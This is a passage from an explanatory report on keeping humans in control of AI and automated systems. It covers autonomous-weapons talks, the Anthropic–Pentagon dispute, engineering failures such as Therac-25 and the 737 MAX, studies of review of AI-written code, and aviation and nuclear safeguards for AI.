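Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the last night of the talks from a pro-treaty point of view. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By half past three, the proposal used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included the prohibitions.

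Under the agreed mandate, a group of government experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Most countries did this with anti-personnel landmines, which they banned in a separate 1997 treaty that the United States and Russia never joined.

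Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not have applied to the Minab strike, because people approved it. The UN guidance that JURIST cites defines autonomous weapons as those that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company can also try to set limits through its contracts. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Anthropic sought assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and that the government refused any restrictions. Pentagon policy allows the military to use AI models for any lawful purpose, according to the Arms Control Association. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that threaten national security.

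The government holds that the chain of command should decide how the military uses AI. The White House wants contracts to ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly change a system that troops depend on. The concern is serious because a supplier that withdrew its model during an operation could put soldiers in danger, and voters can't remove a company's executives.

The best argument for Anthropic's limits is that US policy bans no type of autonomous weapon, so "any lawful use" permits a great deal. A developer may also know better than its customers where its model is unreliable. But a contract restricts only one company's products, and the Pentagon can buy from another.

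Courts have ruled differently on two designations made under different laws. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November. Neither decision settles how much human judgment the use of force requires.

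### Nuclear weapons

Governments agree more readily on human control of nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should control that decision. These are political commitments that no court can enforce. The Senate's defence bill would go further by forbidding the military to let AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, according to NOTUS.

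The word "informing" in the 2022 text matters because a president might have only minutes to respond to a reported attack, and could make the final decision while relying entirely on software's interpretation of the radar. Real attacks are so rare that most of the software's alarms would be false. A rule that covers only the final decision leaves the same gap as the rules on conventional targeting.

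### Which safeguards could catch an outdated target?

Checking the age of the information is the most direct safeguard against an error like the one in Minab. US doctrine already requires current target data and a review of all available intelligence, according to Just Security. The risk was well known. In 1999, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because it had relied on an outdated map.

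Suppose 0.5% of the sites in a target database change from military to civilian use each year (an invented rate). After ten years without checks, about 49 of every 1,000 entries will be wrong, compared with at most about 5 if every entry has been checked within the past year.

The date someone last compared the building with recent evidence matters more than the date of the last review, because staff reviewed the Minab site several times without correcting its entry. This comparison must also be harder to skip than the warnings commanders bypassed before the war. A better system would block an expired target until an analyst had examined new images, and record the name of anyone who overrode the block.

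A no-strike list names places that forces must not attack, such as schools and hospitals. It could have saved the school if the school was listed and planners checked their targets against the list. ProPublica reported in March that one key unanswered question was whether the school was on the list. If the people who compile the list and the people who choose targets rely on the same database, an error in that database will appear in both lists. Public maps, an independent source, had marked the building as a school since at least 2013.

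Training and legal review would probably have helped less. A well-trained planner might have asked when somebody last checked the entry, but would still have needed newer evidence to correct it. Military lawyers review targets at each level of command, but Just Security notes that a legal review based on the outdated classification wouldn't have found the error.

The Pentagon set up civilian-harm teams under a 2022 plan to find such evidence, and assigned about 200 people to the work. Before a campaign, the teams would map where civilians lived and moved, and check and update the no-strike list. After a strike, they would help establish what had gone wrong. Former staff told ProPublica that the preparatory work would have started months before the war with Iran.

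By then, most of the teams were gone. Former staff estimated that the Pentagon had cut about 90% of the program. Central Command went from ten specialists to one, then refilled "a handful" of posts for the war. The program's main office, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). It also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and began developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments, though few people remain to check the assistant's work.

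Critics of the program argued that existing law and targeting procedures already protect civilians, and that more oversight could make commanders too hesitant. No one has published a count of the bad targets the teams caught. The former staff who think they could have prevented civilian deaths are defending their own work, although checking for schools near a naval base was their job. Officials told Turse that the Pentagon doesn't let the nine people left at the center examine major incidents, so they can't investigate what happened in Minab.

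## How have engineers and operators been misled by computers?

Engineers have trusted wrong computer analyses and approved structures that later failed, and operators have kept machines running while the machines were hurting people. An engineer usually has months to find a mistake in a computed design, while the operator of a running system may have seconds. The Hartford roof, the Sleipner A platform, the Therac-25 and the Boeing 737 MAX all involved ordinary software, not AI. People could easily make the same mistakes with AI, which also adds some new difficulties.

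### The Hartford roof

At 4:19 a.m. on January 18, 1978, the roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut fell 25 metres to the floor during a snowstorm. The arena was empty, but five thousand basketball fans had left a few hours earlier. *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte, 2001) attributes much of the failure to the engineers' overconfidence in a computer analysis.

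The roof was a space frame, a lattice of steel bars about 91 by 110 metres. Its unusual design saved money, and the engineers used software that was then state of the art to verify that it was safe. Their model left out the smaller bars that braced the main ones, and applied the roof's weight only where the main bars met. The investigators hired by the city concluded that a fuller model would have revealed the instability.

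A long, thin bar under compression fails by buckling, or bowing sideways, and a brace at its midpoint makes buckling much harder. The design specified a brace every 15 feet (4.6 metres) along the top bars at the roof's edges, but the finished roof had one only every 30 feet. A hand calculation shows how much this matters. For a slender bar with hinged ends, the load that causes buckling is

*P* = π²*EI*/*L*²,

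where *E* is the stiffness of the steel, *I* depends on the shape of the bar's cross-section and *L* is the distance between braces. Doubling *L* divides *P* by four, so without the midpoint braces such a bar could carry only a quarter as much. ASCE (2020) reports that some bars were overloaded by more than 800%, and the roof collapsed under about half the load it should have been able to bear.

The formula takes a minute to use, but an engineer who assumed the midpoint braces were effective would have entered 15 feet and repeated the computer's mistake. To get the right answer, someone had to check how the bars were joined.

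The engineers also had evidence from the building itself. When workers raised the frame into position, it sagged twice as far as the analysis predicted. The engineers replied that such differences were to be expected. A subcontractor then struggled to attach panels to the distorted frame, and the project manager told him to deal with the problem or take responsibility for delays. A photograph taken during construction shows two of the top bars bowing. The city had not required the independent peer review that it usually demanded for such large projects.

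Investigators disagreed about exactly how the failure began, and the design firm disputed the main report. But a frame that sags twice as far as predicted is much less stiff than its model, whichever bar fails first.

### The Sleipner A platform

On August 23, 1991, a crew was lowering the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, into a fjord so they could float the deck into place above it. A wall gave way, water rushed in and the base sank, imploding on the way down. Nobody was injured, but the accident cost about $700 million.

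The designers had used finite element analysis, in which software divides a structure into many small pieces and approximates the forces in each. The analysis underestimated the shear force at the ends of the wall, where the water pressure tended to slice the wall away from its supports. *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), from NAFEMS, an association of engineers who use simulation, puts the error at about 45%. An account based on a report by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF puts it at 47%.

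The designers checked some of the software's results by hand. The software examined several thousand places on the structure under several hundred combinations of loads and identified the critical places for engineers to check. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) reports that the ends of this wall weren't among them. The software had underestimated the force there, and the design rules overestimated the wall's strength. Like a radiologist who doesn't look closely at an unmarked scan, the engineers made an error of omission, and the project's expensive quality checks missed it too.

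A simple hand calculation would have given the correct force. Water presses evenly along a wall supported at both ends, so each end carries half the force. Water 65 metres deep exerts about 65 tonnes per square metre. The figures in NAFEMS's example imply a wall 5 metres wide, so each metre of its height carries about 325 tonnes, or roughly 160 tonnes at each end. An analysis that was 45% too low would have given about 90 tonnes. NAFEMS thinks the original engineers never did this check.

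This calculation alone might not have saved the platform. The wall failed at a depth of about 65 metres, but the design rules predicted it would hold to 120. An engineer who calculated the right force and then applied those rules could still have approved the wall, though a large discrepancy between that force and the computer's figure would at least have given them a reason to investigate. Extending some of the steel reinforcement higher up the wall would have been cheap and would have let it withstand about 20 more metres of water.

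Collins and colleagues, two of whom the design firm had hired to study the failure, conclude that engineers should always do such calculations. The replacement platform shows that this is practical even for a very complicated structure. Its engineers used methods from the slide-rule era, and had designed the whole platform and built most of it before the new computer results arrived.

### The Therac-25

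The Therac-25 was a Canadian machine that treated cancer with electrons or X-rays. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries.

The Therac-25 needed a beam about 100 times as strong for X-rays as for electron treatment, because a metal filter in front of the patient absorbed much of the energy. The strong beam was extremely dangerous if the filter was out of place. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that stopped it from firing in an unsafe arrangement. The manufacturer, AECL, left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

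The Therac-20's software had related faults, but nobody recognised them until after the Therac-25 accidents, because the older machine's interlocks had prevented injuries. Years of safe operation with the interlocks were not evidence that the software was safe without them. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL excluded programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

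The operators had little chance of noticing a dangerous fault. Some error messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual didn't explain. After many of these errors, the operator could resume treatment by pressing the "P" key, for "proceed". According to *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, one clinic averaged 40 malfunctions on some days in which the machine delivered too little radiation. An operator involved in one overdose testified that she had become insensitive to the messages. Her instructors had told her that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible.

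In Hamilton, Ontario, on July 26, 1985, the machine stopped five seconds into a treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed "P", as was standard procedure, and the machine stopped again. After the fifth stop, it required a full reset. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, when a typical dose is about 200.

The display was the operator's only information about the dose, and it was wrong, so it would be unfair to call the operator careless. Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make this kind of malfunction end the treatment, but AECL only reduced the number of times an operator could press "P" from five to three. After further accidents, AECL announced a hardware circuit that would shut off the beam after a single unsafe pulse. Leveson and Turner describe this circuit as an independent safety mechanism.

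### The Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike the Therac-25 operators, who trusted their machine too much, the pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners tried to override their planes' computers until they crashed. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing a total of 346 passengers and crew.

Both aircraft had MCAS, software that pushed the nose down automatically in certain conditions. The 737 MAX had two sensors to measure the angle between its wings and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Pilots should have received an alert when the two sensors disagreed, but the alert didn't work on most 737 MAX aircraft.

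Indonesian investigators said in a statement quoted by the Las Vegas Review-Journal that when the first aircraft crashed, its flight manual and crew training did not mention MCAS. Boeing still expected pilots to handle a malfunction. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by its Democratic staff, US guidelines assume that pilots respond to such a problem within four seconds. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing didn't tell the regulator, and the rules didn't require it to.

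The day before the Lion Air crash, on the aircraft's previous flight, another crew had dealt with the same fault. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to flip a pair of switches that cut power to the control MCAS was moving. They landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention the switches, so the next crew never learned what had worked. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times on their flight, and like the copilots of Air France 447, they had to work out what was wrong amid confusing warnings.

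Most of the misplaced trust here was Boeing's. Its engineers relied on a single sensor, and then on pilots to correct MCAS, a system most pilots didn't know existed. The pilots had the authority and the means to override MCAS, but lacked the information they needed to do so.

### What is different about AI

None of these systems was AI, so the cases can't show how often people will make such mistakes with AI. But people could easily work with AI under similar conditions. A structural engineer who examines only the connections that an AI has flagged is checking the design the way Sleipner's designers did. A programmer whose AI reviewer raises 40 trivial warnings a day has the same reasons to dismiss the next one as a Therac-25 operator had.

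Older engineering software usually gives the same answer for the same data, so other engineers can reproduce its mistakes and work out which designs they affect. There are exceptions. AECL couldn't reproduce the Hamilton malfunction, and some of the Therac-25's faults depended on the exact timing of events inside the computer. A large language model can give different answers to the same question, and a small change of wording may change the answer. An engineer who tests it on ten beams therefore learns less about how it will handle an eleventh than they would by testing a conventional program.

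A language model can also give plausible reasons for a wrong answer. The Hartford analysis produced numbers, and the engineers had to supply their own reasons for believing them. A language model checking the same roof might write out the buckling formula, explain every term correctly and then enter 15 feet for *L*. The physics and arithmetic would be right, and only the drawings of the connections, or the roof itself, would reveal the mistake.

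Similarly, a high score on textbook problems in structural engineering would be weak evidence that an AI can check a real roof, because the problems specify where the braces are.

### How people review AI-written code

Software engineers already review a great deal of AI work. AI agents submit changes to a program as pull requests, which somebody reviews before merging them into the project. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) searched more than 33,000 of these from 2024 and 2025 and found 675 that concerned security. The researchers ran an automated scanner, Semgrep, on each project before and after the proposed change to see whether it introduced new security warnings.

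The scanner found new warnings in 104 of the 675 pull requests (15.4%).

| Outcome | Pull requests | With a new security warning |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 354 | 51 (14%) |
| Rejected | 219 | 29 (13%) |
| Still open | 102 | 24 (24%) |

Warnings were about as common in the merged code as in the rejected code, which suggests that reviewers were not rejecting code because of these problems. In the 51 merged pull requests, AI engineering work passed review with a warning that an automated tool could detect. The problems included code that might let an attacker run commands on a server or read private files.

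A warning isn't proof of a flaw, and some reviewers may have known that a particular warning was harmless. The study also had no comparison group of human-written changes, and coding agents have improved since 2025. Reviewers often rejected changes for unrelated reasons, such as inactivity or missing tests. They were much more likely to accept a change from a person or agent with a good record of accepted changes.

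Rabbi and colleagues also found some evidence against the worry that good explanations win approval for bad work. They classified the messages the AI agents wrote to describe their changes. When an agent explained both what it had changed and why, projects accepted the change 45.6% of the time, compared with 58.0% when the message was less complete. But these messages are short and the agents differed in other ways, so this doesn't test whether a long, convincing argument would mislead a reviewer.

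Other studies are more reassuring about the code itself. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined AI pull requests that received no comments and found that 98.5% caused no net change in the number of security vulnerabilities. Most ordinary changes don't touch anything sensitive, which may explain much of the difference from the security-related ones. The 98.5% may also include changes that fixed one vulnerability and added another. It also isn't clear that people write safer code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) cites studies in which AI-generated code frequently introduced vulnerabilities, but also one that found it no worse than human code in this respect.

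Reviewers seem somewhat suspicious of AI-written code. In a 2025 survey of developers cited by *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025), 46% distrusted AI output and 33% trusted it. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments over AI-generated code than over human-written code. The extra rounds could reflect closer attention, or just code that needed more explanation.

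*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of suspicion from the quality of the code. The researchers tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as each reviewed four short files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of an invented AI tool. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others.

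Participants spent up to 60% longer looking at a passage when it was labelled as AI-generated. But their eyes moved across the code in jumps of about the same length, which the researchers interpret as reading it no more thoroughly. The files contained deliberate faults, but the experiment didn't measure how many people found them. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs, so the extra time may have helped. It may also have been wasted, particularly if the reviewer didn't know what to look for. Programmers who learn with AI may have this problem, since debugging was the skill on which they fell furthest behind.

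Reviewing code is also easier in some ways than reviewing a building. A programmer can run a change thousands of times before releasing it and often reverse it afterwards, but an engineer can't load a footbridge until it breaks and then restore it. So even if reviewers became very good at catching errors in AI-written code, that would be only indirect evidence that engineers would catch a wrong assumption about a brace.

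### When a computer catches what people miss

Computers can also find errors that people overlook. After Sleipner A sank, researchers at the University of Toronto analysed the wall with their own software, which used a more realistic model of reinforced concrete. It predicted failure at a depth of 62 metres, close to the actual 65. A second computer analysis, based on a different model, would probably have exposed the error before the platform was built, so the designers' problem was not that they used a computer.

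AI reviewers can read material that human reviewers usually skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals, and several praised the AI for examining the code behind the results. One thought that a human reviewer would never have opened the raw code, and added that if the AI was right about it, the paper's core data were wrong.

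These comments show that AI can catch serious errors, but not how often it does so or how many false alarms it raises. Confirming its findings also takes work. One scientist who thought an AI reviewer was correct admitted not having read all the code, and another checked an AI's claim with a different AI tool.

AI reviewers also concentrate on a narrower set of problems than human reviewers do. Zhong and colleagues found that more than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments concerned improvements or defects in the code, while people also discussed testing, asked what the code was for and shared knowledge. A reviewer who asks what a change is for may discover that it solves the wrong problem, even if every line works.

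Even a very capable AI reviewer would have had no information about the missing braces if it had received only the Hartford engineers' computer model. It might have found the problem if it had also received the measured sag and the photograph of the bowing bars, although the engineers already knew about the sag and dismissed it.

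## What safeguards does engineering use?

Engineers protect the public from bad AI advice in two main ways. A licensed engineer can take personal responsibility for the work, or a team can design the system so that a missed error does no harm. Bridges and buildings depend mostly on the engineer's judgment, while aircraft and nuclear plants depend more on this kind of design. Independent checks help in both cases.

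### What an engineer's seal certifies

In the US, an engineer who seals a drawing certifies that they are competent in its subject and that they directed and controlled the work. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an ethics ruling from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), defines responsible charge as active engagement in the work "from conception to completion". The engineer must make the engineering decisions personally or supervise the people who make them. Reviewing finished drawings without having taken part in the design doesn't count as responsible charge.

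A strict reading of this definition would bar an engineer from sealing plans that an AI produced from a single prompt, no matter how carefully the engineer checked them afterwards. The ruling itself, Case 24-02, is more flexible.

The case concerns an environmental engineer, "Engineer A", who had to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and draw up plans for changing the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The mentor who used to review Engineer A's reports had retired, so Engineer A used unfamiliar AI software to draft both the report and the plans. Engineer A checked the report's key facts against journal articles and searched online for copied phrases, but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client then found that some dimensions were misaligned and that the plans left out safety features required by local regulations.

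The society's ethics board decided that the thorough review had kept the report under Engineer A's direction and control. But it called this use of AI partly unethical because Engineer A had put the client's private information into the software without permission and had left out technical citations. It ruled that using AI for the plans was acceptable in principle, but that Engineer A had sealed them without proper verification and so had failed to maintain responsible charge.

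The board also concluded that engineers have no general duty to tell clients they used AI, unless a contract requires it. But in its discussion, the board said that the AI's large contribution warranted disclosure under the society's code, so engineers would be wise to tell their clients.

The board compares AI to an intern and says the engineer should set the constraints, challenge the recommendations and understand the result before accepting it. This is good advice, but an intern who doesn't know the local safety rules may ask about them, whereas the drafting tool left the safety features out. The ruling also gives little guidance on harder cases, such as when an engineer spends two days checking the plans and still misses something. It requires "at least the same level of scrutiny" as human work, which may be too little if the AI's mistakes are harder to spot.

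Engineers faced similar questions about earlier software. In 1990, the board allowed them to seal documents prepared with computer-aided design software. In 1998, it objected when an engineer with no relevant experience offered construction design services using a CD-ROM advertised with the words "never designed a highway before? No problem."

ASCE's *Policy Statement 573* (2024) states that AI can't be held accountable and can't replace a licensed engineer's judgment, but it doesn't specify how an engineer should check AI's work. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors treats AI as a tool that its rules don't directly ban. NSPE's *Position Statement No. 03-1774* (2023) goes further by asking that people who design, develop or oversee AI with a direct impact on public safety meet the same standards as licensed engineers. This would cover the makers of a program that checks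 bridge designs, even though they don't seal the drawings.

Outside the US, *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) covers the AI systems themselves. It comes from Bureau Veritas, a French classification society that sets technical rules for ships and inspects them.

### Independent checks

Engineer A's mentor had provided a second opinion, which the AI couldn't replace. A second engineer can recalculate a design with a different method or make a rough estimate by hand. Engineers can also put a known weight on the finished structure and compare how much it sags with the prediction. This tests the real joints and braces, so it doesn't rely on the drawings showing them correctly.

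A second check is useful only if it catches errors that the first one missed. Suppose the first check misses 10% of errors. If the second also misses 10%, independently of the first, the two together miss 1% (0.1 × 0.1). If the second check is identical to the first, they still miss 10%. The table adds two more cases, and all the figures are invented.

| Second check | Errors left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
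| Independent, misses 10% of errors | 10 |
| Identical to the first | 100 |
| Similar AI, misses 10% overall but 60% of those the first check missed | 60 |
| Independent hand estimate, misses 40% of errors | 40 |

The hand estimate misses four times as many errors as the similar AI when each is used alone, but it is the better second check. An engineer choosing a second tool should therefore consider both its accuracy and how its mistakes differ from the first tool's.

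Two AI systems from different companies can still make the same mistake if they learned from similar data or received the same drawings. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) raise a related concern that one fault could affect every reactor that uses the same AI.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) suggests that an AI tool may not need formal qualification (proof that it is fit for its purpose) if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If an organisation relies on the output without such a check, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

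It is hard to fully check the output of a tool whose job is to find problems. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a tool that suggests aviation hazards based on past safety reports. An expert must review every suggestion before it enters a document used for certification. The expert can reject a far-fetched hazard, but won't find a missing one just by reading the list.

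ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, considers the same problem in *Applying AI to safety critical product development* (2026). If an AI tool that reviews software requirements misses a defect, engineers may not find it until late in development, when it is expensive to fix and may affect safety. ELISA relies partly on later development steps to catch such defects, but these steps will help less if the people doing them assume that the tool has already found everything.

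### Safety cases and backups

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It is common in functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with hazards from control systems that malfunction or fail to act.

Suppose a chemical plant wants an AI to adjust the heating of a tank that could burst at 250 °C. Engineers first do a hazard analysis, which means working out what could go wrong and how bad it would be. They then limit the conditions in which the AI can be used, for example to the chemicals they have tested it with. Finally, they add a simple thermostat that cuts off the heat at 200 °C, whatever the AI does.

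If the AI overheats the tank once a year and the thermostat fails one time in 1,000, the tank will reach a dangerous temperature about once in 1,000 years. The engineers need to know how often the AI overheats the tank, but not why. They must also give the thermostat its own sensor. If it shares a thermometer with the AI and that thermometer reads too low, the backup will fail exactly when they need it. (The makers of the Therac-25 removed much of this kind of protection from their machine.)

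*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the consultancy Adelard for the UK nuclear regulator, explains why AI makes hazard analysis harder and limits what testing can prove. Developers often can't specify exactly what an AI should do in every situation, and they can't easily see how it reaches its answers.

Testing a single system to a high standard takes a long time. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails in fewer than one use in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 realistic tests without a failure. If two layers of protection fail independently, each in fewer than one use in 100, both will fail together in fewer than one use in 10,000. Showing that each layer meets its limit takes only about 300 tests without a failure, though engineers would also need good evidence that the failures are independent.

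Standards for AI are still developing. Adelard lists two from 2024, ISO/IEC 5469 on AI in functional safety and ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles, along with a report on AI in functional safety by Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology. According to Nuclear Engineering International, no AI standard is universally accepted, and practical guidance is hard to get from those that exist.

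Traditional aviation standards rely on written requirements for what each part must do. Machine learning doesn't fit this approach well, because the software's behaviour comes largely from its training data. EASA therefore proposes "learning assurance", which requires developers to show that their data are correct and representative, that the model works on new data and that it copes with all foreseeable conditions.

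Engineers must also define the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the AI is meant to work. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that this domain has no safety gaps. One method it suggests is to divide the domain into small boxes and examine each one. With three conditions, such as speed, altitude and visibility, and ten ranges for each, there are 1,000 boxes. With ten conditions there are 10 billion, so this method favours AI with a narrow task.

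### Europe's levels of AI in aviation

EASA divides AI into four levels according to how much it does and what is left for a person to do. The subdivisions in the table come from EASA's March 2024 guidance.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Doesn't interact with it directly |
| 1 | Improves the person's information (1A) or helps them choose what to do (1B) | Makes every decision and carries out every action |
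| 2 | Carries out some actions, on tasks assigned in advance (2A) or as a partner that can swap tasks with the person (2B) | Oversees the AI, can override it at any time and remains accountable |
| 3A | Makes and carries out decisions | Monitors from a distance |
| 3B | Makes and carries out decisions | Takes no part |

At Level 2B, for example, the AI might control an aircraft's speed during descent while the pilot controls its attitude (the angle at which it flies).

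EASA recognises that a person in the loop also needs a workable role, with training, alerts and a way to override the system and recover. It suggests that regulators ask whether this role is realistic when something goes wrong, as Boeing should have done with the 737 MAX.

EASA's proposed rules, published in November 2025, cover Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, and a second proposal is meant to connect them to the rules for each part of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that adds Level 3. None of this is binding yet. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog post by mefby, reports that the draft guidance includes "delegated oversight", in which a separate system takes over monitoring from a human.

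For now, EASA plans to keep machine learning out of the most critical functions. It grades aircraft components from A, where an error could be catastrophic, to E, where an error would not affect safety. The 2024 guidance would initially allow no machine learning at grades A or B, and would allow systems trained on data without labelled answers only at grade D. In *Navigating the Runway*, EASA told the trade publication Halldale that the 2025 proposal also limits how critical AI systems can be at first and forbids those that affect safety from learning while in operation.

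The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers. This would rule out much of Level 2. Pilots have jobs to protect, but they also know what it is like to take over when automation fails. Ordinary autopilots already act without a pilot approving each movement, so the association's argument is strongest for AI whose behaviour nobody can fully explain.

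### How close can AI get to a nuclear reactor?

The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC paper sorts uses of AI by their autonomy and how much harm a failure could cause. An AI that helps design a reactor's safety system could cause great harm, but engineers have time to verify its output before anyone acts on it. An AI that controls or protects a running reactor may not leave them enough time to do this. Either the AI must work properly, or more robust equipment must prevent harm when it fails.

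The regulators suggest pairing AI with the simplest possible conventional technology and limiting its outputs to a safe range. They don't ban AI from safety functions, but they think some uses would be very hard to justify. In 2024, they knew of no way to calculate how likely an AI component was to fail. Their paper sets out principles and isn't formal guidance.

They also warn against counting on the operator as a backup. Reactor operators can memorise the logic of their existing circuits and compare one instrument with another, but they may become complacent about an AI whose workings they can't see.

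Even an AI with no safety role can make a plant rely on its backup systems more often. In one of the regulators' examples, an AI recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbine. The turbine then has more unexpected shutdowns, which make the reactor shut down too. If the number of shutdowns triples, the protection system has three times as many chances to fail.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides and found its existing rules generally sufficient to accommodate AI. The finding doesn't establish that any particular AI is safe. A contractor's analysis found possible gaps in 71 guides, Nuclear Engineering International reports. Most of the rules require a task to be done without specifying that a human must do it. But models of a reactor's emergency cooling must be based on physics, so an AI trained only on past data couldn't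 replace them. The contractor also recommended new guidance on fail-safe design and on testing for rare events, according to the NRC.

### Should engineers rely on a person or a backup?

A backup is easier to test than a person's judgment. The chemical plant can trip its thermostat 1,000 times and count the failures. Neither NSPE's ruling nor ASCE's policy calls for measuring how many errors engineers catch before they seal a drawing. Unlike a thermostat, an engineer can also get bored or come to trust the AI after a year without problems.

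But a backup protects only against dangers that its designers foresaw. The thermostat won't react if the AI mixes the wrong chemicals and produces a poisonous gas at 90 °C, while an operator might smell it. A backup also needs something safe to switch to. A heater can turn off, but an aircraft in flight has to hand control to a simpler system or a pilot.

In footbridge design, the closest equivalent to an off switch is a bridge that stays up if one beam fails. This protects people if the engineer approves one bad beam, but not if the AI made the same mistake on every beam, so the engineer still needs to check the design with a separate calculation.

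Even with backups, somebody has to be responsible for choosing 200 °C as the limit and for giving the thermostat its own sensor.

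## Which measures help people catch AI errors?

When no backup can stop a bad decision, someone has to notice that the AI's advice is wrong. The most promising measure tested so far is a case-by-case warning about how far to trust the advice. Asking people to decide before they see the advice also helps them resist errors, but it can make them reject good advice. Ordinary explanations help little. Nearly all of this evidence comes from written cases or online volunteers.

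*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) sorts most measures into those that get people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help people understand the AI and how reliable it is. Employers can also change the job, for instance by limiting how many cases each person reviews.

### Explanations

Developers add explanations in the hope that people who see bad reasoning will reject the conclusion. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 clinicians, who diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure that included chest X-rays. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%. A standard AI model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if the model's output came with an explanation.

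The researchers also showed the clinicians models deliberately trained to be biased, such as one that tended to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The clinicians' accuracy fell 11.3 points below the baseline when they saw no explanations and 9.1 points below it when they did. The difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse with explanations to 7.2 points better).

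The explanations were heatmaps, which mark the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the model. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heatmaps showed the biased models were using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To benefit, a clinician had to notice that the marked area was bone, guess why a model might use it and conclude that the model's pneumonia score was worthless. So letting clinicians review the basis for a recommendation, as the FDA requires of exempt software, doesn't ensure that they will reject bad advice.

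Later studies also found little benefit from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding an explanation raised it to 88.5%, a further increase that could be due to chance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without written explanations and 37.7% of the time with them. Explanations can even mislead people, as in a study cited by *AI Consilium*, where explanations written by a language model made physicians agree with its diagnoses more often, although the explanations contained errors.

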